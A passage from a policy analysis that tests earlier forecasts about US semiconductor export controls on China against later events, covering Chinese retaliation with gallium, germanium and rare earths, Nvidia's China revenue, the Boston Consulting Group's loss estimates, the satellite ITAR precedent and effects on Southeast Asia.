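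Congress continued anyway, and on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the key lawmakers to agree to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. This greatly improved the act's chances, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that negotiators had softened the part on servicing. ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China, work that an earlier version had banned outright. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called the bill "extremely unwise" and was planning to appeal directly to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

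The bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The Dutch protests are good evidence that broader controls strain the alliance, but they do not establish the rest of Fuller's forecast, that foreign companies would then build a supply chain without American technology. The bill would give them a reason to try, because US controls reach ASML and Tokyo Electron partly through the American technology in their products.

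### What Olson expected from China

Olson wrote in June 2023 that Chinese rhetoric had become more aggressive but that the practical response had been "fairly muted". He did not expect that restraint to last. He thought China could make the controls more damaging to the United States until Washington withdrew some of them or hesitated to add more.

One way China could respond was to cut supplies of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Olson put China's share of production at about 90 per cent. OSW gives 70 per cent of mining and 85 per cent of ore processing in 2022. A cut in supply would have been awkward for President Biden, who was trying to speed up the move to green energy.

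China could also obstruct American companies that relied on its market, and Olson named Apple, Nike and DuPont among the most exposed. Officials could do this without formal sanctions, by holding extra safety inspections, refusing licences or repeatedly finding errors in paperwork. Olson thought this might already have begun, because China had recently banned the American memory-chip maker Micron from key infrastructure projects over "serious network security risks".

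Olson cautioned that either weapon could also hurt China because the two economies were so closely connected. He thought a carefully targeted approach might avoid this. The Micron ban fits that description, since it hit one company and only some of its customers.

China's treatment of the Netherlands supports his reasoning. Chinese diplomats lobbied The Hague before the 2023 rules, and the commerce ministry warned that Washington was sacrificing its allies' interests. But OSW considered the overall response mild and attributed this to the fact that Chinese chipmakers still needed Dutch machines to make legacy chips.

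### Retaliation for chip controls

The muted period ended on 3 July 2023, twenty days after Olson's article, when China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August (Zhang, 2023, *China's export restrictions on germanium and gallium shake up global order*). Both metals are used in chips, but neither is a rare earth. OSW put China's share of world trade at about 80 per cent for gallium and 60 per cent for germanium.

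Beijing cited national security for the move, but CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* says observers broadly saw it as retaliation for the American, Japanese and Dutch chip controls. The timing fits that view, because the Dutch government had published its new rules three days earlier.

A licensing requirement can work as a ban if officials do not grant licences. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to Chinese customs data, China had exported no gallium or germanium to the United States that year. In September 2024, Beijing also began requiring licences for exports of antimony, another metal with military uses.

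On 3 December 2024 China formally banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States and tightened checks on graphite. The connection with chips is clear here, since BIS had just restricted high-bandwidth memory, and CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* calls the ban rapid retaliation. But direct trade in gallium and germanium had already been halted for most of a year, and the ban put that halt into law.

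Beijing started with licences for two minor metals, waited 17 months before imposing a ban, and aimed the ban at one country, which suggests that it shared Olson's concern about China harming itself. Still, each time China withholds a metal, its customers have more reason to pay for another source. The metals occur in many countries, and China's advantage is mainly its low prices. Fortune noted that supply worries were already encouraging efforts to develop American deposits, while Washington had formed a minerals partnership with the EU and 15 other countries.

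### Retaliation for tariffs

In April 2025, China turned to the rare earths that Olson had named, mainly in response to President Trump's new tariffs rather than to chip controls. China at first matched the tariff rates exactly. But equal tariffs hurt China more because it sells more to the United States than it buys, as Combs (2025) explained in testimony to a US congressional commission. Beijing compensated with other measures, above all export restrictions on seven rare earths, which it announced on 4 April. It had already restricted tungsten and four other minerals in February, also in response to tariffs, according to ORF America's *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls*.

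*China's mineral export restrictions* (Swedish Institute of International Affairs, 2025) likewise finds that China's controls of 2023 and 2024 were mainly a response to US technology restrictions, while those of 2025 were mainly a tool in the tariff war. Olson was therefore right about what China would use to retaliate, but the rare-earth controls are poor evidence for how China responds to chip controls alone.

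In October 2025 Beijing went further, adding more rare earths to the list and claiming control over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. A factory in a third country could therefore need Chinese permission to sell such products. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this claim with the method the United States has long used for semiconductors.

Beijing suspended these October measures for a year as part of a broad deal after a summit between Trump and Xi. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. It also extended a separate suspension of the December 2024 ban. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) specifies that sales to American military users remain banned.

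| Chinese measure | Announced | Main cause | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | July 2023 | Chip controls | Outside both suspensions |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | December 2024 | Chip controls | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | Tariffs | In force |
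| Wider rare-earth controls, including goods made abroad | October 2025 | Trade dispute | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Olson had suggested that Chinese pressure might persuade Washington to withdraw some of its controls. Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, soon after Beijing suspended its October measures. The timing fits Olson's suggestion but does not prove that Trump allowed the sales in exchange for the suspension, and Nvidia had its own reasons to lobby for them. A year later, Congress was preparing to tighten the rules again, and both Chinese suspensions were due to expire in January.

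## What did they think the controls would cost companies and trade?

The foundation's writers expected other costs besides Chinese retaliation. The controls directly reduce American companies' sales, and Olson thought the greater damage would come later. Chip companies fund research from their sales, so if they lose Chinese customers, they have less to spend on research and their products may eventually lose their lead. Reinsch and Benson made the same argument, and thought the losses would grow each year under a fixed threshold and could leave companies short of capital.

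Olson added that American companies would lose technical contact as well as money. Designers, toolmakers and manufacturers in different countries constantly exchange information about what works, and a company that leaves China loses access to some of it.

### The Boston Consulting Group estimate

Olson, citing the Boston Consulting Group, wrote that American chip companies would lose 18 per cent of the global market and 37 per cent of their revenue if they could not do business in China. The figures come from *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, commissioned the study, though the consultants took full responsibility for its conclusions.

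The 18 is a number of percentage points. Varas and Varadarajan estimated that the American share of the world chip market would fall from 48 to 30 per cent, and that revenue would fall from $226 billion to $143 billion:

(48 − 30) ÷ 48 ≈ 37%

(226 − 143) ÷ 226 ≈ 37%

Olson's two figures therefore describe the same loss, first in points of market share and then as a proportion of sales.

The estimate assumes that Washington bans all chip sales to Chinese customers and that Beijing responds by banning American software, phones, computers and data-centre equipment. The October 2022 rule was far narrower, and Reinsch and Benson noted that it directly affected relatively few chips.

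The 37 per cent also includes some of the damage to innovation that Olson feared. He presented the whole figure as lost Chinese business and then added weaker innovation as a further cost, so he partly counted the same damage twice. Varas and Varadarajan attributed $62 billion of the loss, about 27 per cent of revenue, to Chinese customers having to replace American chips, and another $25 billion to research cuts, which would make American products less competitive everywhere. A $4 billion gain from shifts among device makers reduced the total to $83 billion.

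Varas and Varadarajan calculated that companies would cut research spending by about 30 per cent if they kept it at the same share of revenue, and by up to 60 per cent if they put shareholders' returns first.

They also modelled a milder case, in which Washington kept only its existing restrictions on listed companies such as Huawei. American companies would still lose 8 percentage points of market share and 16 per cent of revenue, partly because other Chinese buyers would look for safer suppliers in case Washington restricted them next. This case is closer to the real policy but does not match it either, because the October 2022 rule covered every buyer in China, though only for certain products. The study also did not estimate toolmakers' losses.

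A newer estimate, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has the same limitation. ITIF modelled several degrees of separation between the United States and China. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls*, it forecast that a full break would cut American chip research by 24 per cent, or about $14 billion. In *Decoupling Risks* (2025), ITIF acknowledged that Washington had actually imposed only "a limited set of export controls". Its forecast is also not a fully independent check, because it took some of its market shares from Boston Consulting Group reports.

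### What Nvidia lost

Reinsch and Benson expected the rule to have a small immediate effect on chip companies and a large one on toolmakers. Nvidia's accounts support the forecast for chip companies. The figures below, from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, count sales by the location of the customer's headquarters, so they include some chips that never entered China. They also include products other than AI chips.

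| Year ending in late January | Sales to customers from China and Hong Kong | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's Chinese sales doubled in the year to January 2025, when both the 2022 and 2023 rules were in force. The company had kept designing chips that complied with them.

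The large loss came in April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence for the H20. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and supplies it had promised to buy. Washington granted some licences in August, but Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts the resulting H20 sales at only about $60 million.

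Nvidia's research spending nevertheless rose by 43 per cent that year, to $18.5 billion, while its Chinese sales fell by a fifth. Sales to American companies more than made up the difference, almost doubling from $77 billion to $150 billion as those companies built data centres for AI.

By the autumn of 2026 Nvidia depended little on China. It had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter ending in October, assuming no sales of AI processors to Chinese data centres. Its revenue was $115.8 billion, of which licensed Chinese sales made up $2.4 billion, or 2 per cent. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that the company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast too.

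None of this shows what Nvidia would have earned without the controls. The AI boom and the controls happened at the same time, and a company can grow quickly while still losing sales. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the Chinese opportunity at $50 billion for the year if the company could offer competitive products, as Fortune (2025) reported. That is about $30 billion more than Nvidia sold to Chinese customers in roughly the same period. Nvidia spent 8.6 per cent of its revenue on research that year, and at that rate the missing sales would have paid for about $2.6 billion more:

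$30 billion × 0.086 ≈ $2.6 billion

This would have raised Nvidia's research budget by about 14 per cent, but the true loss is probably smaller. Huang was lobbying to sell in China and had reason to give a high estimate of the market. Some of the chips might otherwise have gone to other customers, and Beijing might have restricted imports anyway.

Nvidia also probably would not have spent the extra money on research. In the quarter to October 2026 it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, more than its entire research budget for the previous financial year. Nvidia had enough capital that losing revenue from sales would not have weakened its research.

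But an American lead also depends on how much Chinese competitors can spend on research. The think tank ITIF argued in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* that selling advanced chips in China denies Chinese chipmakers the chance to grow large enough to compete abroad. If Huawei takes an order that Nvidia has to refuse, Huawei has more money for research even if Nvidia spends as much as before, and Nvidia's accounts don't show that gain.

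### Did toolmakers lose more?

Steinfeld writes in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that American toolmakers stopped installing equipment and withdrew staff from Chinese factories within days of the October 2022 rule. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, written after the 2023 update, describes the effect on some toolmakers' revenue as significant and warns of long-term harm to their research. China was the largest customer for many of them.

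Yet the same CSIS analysis quotes observers who complained that Washington was handing out licences "like they're candy". Fuller had also found generous licensing and a surge in Chinese orders for foreign tools in late 2023. Reinsch and Benson were probably right that toolmakers had more to lose than chip designers, but the early losses may have been smaller than they thought. Some customers may have bought early because they feared stricter rules, which would leave fewer orders for later years.

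### Designing out and the satellite precedent

In the longer term, Reinsch and Benson worried about designing out, where companies in other countries develop products without US technology so that US export controls don't apply to them. They thought no country could yet do this for chips or chipmaking tools, but that it might take only a few years. They cited the commercial satellite industry as a precedent, writing that the American share of the world market had shrunk from 75 to 25 per cent "in a few years".

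In March 1999 the US government moved commercial satellites back under its arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A foreign buyer could then need American permission for a satellite because of a single American part. The French company Alcatel responded with a satellite marketed as "ITAR-free", and The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share rose from around 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004.

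The American share did fall, but the figures vary depending on what is counted. The 75 and 25 per cent match a report by the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that wanted looser rules. Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York, dates those figures to 1995 and 2005, so the decline took ten years and is measured from four years before the stricter rules. SpaceRef's *AIA Welcomes Long-Awaited Congressional Action on Satellite Export Control Reform* reports that the association also put the fall at 65 to as low as 30 per cent.

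American manufacturers won 75 per cent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, between 1995 and 1999, but only 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2000, according to Satellite Today (2000). A study of the whole year found a share of 45 per cent and attributed the decline mainly to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. TerraDaily reports that the study also named stronger European competition as a major cause.

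The most thorough challenge to the precedent is Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020), a commentary for CSIS, where Reinsch and Benson also worked. The American share of manufacturing revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05. But it had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached a record 69 per cent in 2013, while the strict rules still applied.

Hoffner gives several other reasons for the fall. The dot-com crash and the 2001 recession hurt the industry, and the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt around the same time. Europe and China were also building their own space industries regardless of US policy. The timing of revenue also makes it harder to attribute the fall to the change in controls. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, at least three years after the order, so much of the 1996–98 revenue came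 from satellites ordered under the earlier ITAR controls.

Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had given up the ITAR-free satellites by 2013. US investigators later found that the most profitable model had contained controlled American parts all along, because some American suppliers had failed to get export licences.

Strict controls can still cause companies to lose orders, and the collapse in 2000 is hard to explain without them. In a government survey covering 2009 to 2012, 257 respondents said the rules had encouraged foreign organisations to design out or avoid American space products. But the history does not support the claim that there was a lasting fall from 75 to 25 per cent, or that export rules caused all of it.

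Foreign companies should also find it harder to design American technology out of chips than out of satellites. Under the foreign direct product rule, they would have to replace American machines and software as well as American parts.

Chinese factories can more easily avoid American toolmakers by buying from Chinese, Japanese or European ones. According to a 2024 analysis on the website The Republic of Agora, the controls had "turbocharged" this effort. Switching suppliers costs American companies sales, but the replacement tools may still contain US technology. CSIS also says Beijing has long pressured Chinese buyers to avoid American chips, so the controls strengthened an existing policy.

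### Too many legacy chips?

Reinsch and Benson warned that the controls might add to Chinese overcapacity in legacy chips, the older types that go into cars, appliances and industrial machines. Chinese companies that cannot get tools for advanced chips can still buy tools for older ones, and government money then goes into making those. A chip factory is so expensive to build that its owner will usually keep it running even when demand is weak, which pushes down prices. American companies that make legacy chips would then lose revenue, even though the controls do not restrict their products.

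China did invest in legacy chips. CSIS describes a January 2023 plan for China's main state chip fund and a local investor to put almost $2 billion into a legacy-chip factory in Wuxi. Chan (2025), in *Geopolitics and Global Value Chain in East Asia*, found China "doubling down" on legacy chips, helped by its large industrial clusters and by demand from carmakers and 5G networks. This shows that capacity is growing, but there is overcapacity only if factories produce more than customers will buy at a profitable price.

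If a glut of legacy chips comes, it will be hard to tell how much the controls caused it. Varas and Varadarajan looked at five other industries in which Chinese manufacturers had expanded, including solar panels and flat-panel displays, and found that the profit margins of leading foreign companies fell by 50 to 90 per cent. The Chinese manufacturers had state support and access to foreign technology in those industries, so they might have expanded in legacy chips even without American controls.

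### Southeast Asia

Reinsch and Benson thought other Asian countries could gain from both sides of the dispute. Companies dropping Chinese suppliers would need new places to manufacture, and Southeast Asia was an obvious choice. Companies trying to avoid American technology might also build there. Several countries in the region already had experience assembling, testing and packaging chips, the last stages before a chip goes into a product.

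The foundation's October 2023 roundtable with the Singapore Institute of International Affairs covered the same opportunity. The Hinrich Foundation summary advises Southeast Asian economies against investing heavily in leading-edge chip factories, because a few companies and countries already dominate that business. It suggests electronic components, assembly, testing and packaging instead. The summary gives no costs or forecasts, so its advice is general.

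Neither the article nor the summary covers the controls' possible costs to the region in much detail. Chan, of the National University of Singapore, expected tighter controls to hurt chip-related manufacturing in Singapore and Malaysia, which depends on American technology. She also thought that limited access to American AI chips would slow data centre construction in the region, and that Washington would press governments to stop companies from re-exporting chips to China. In November 2026, BIS introduced a licence requirement for chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which supports her concern about access. A country can gain packaging work from the US-China split and still find it harder to buy chips for its own data centres.
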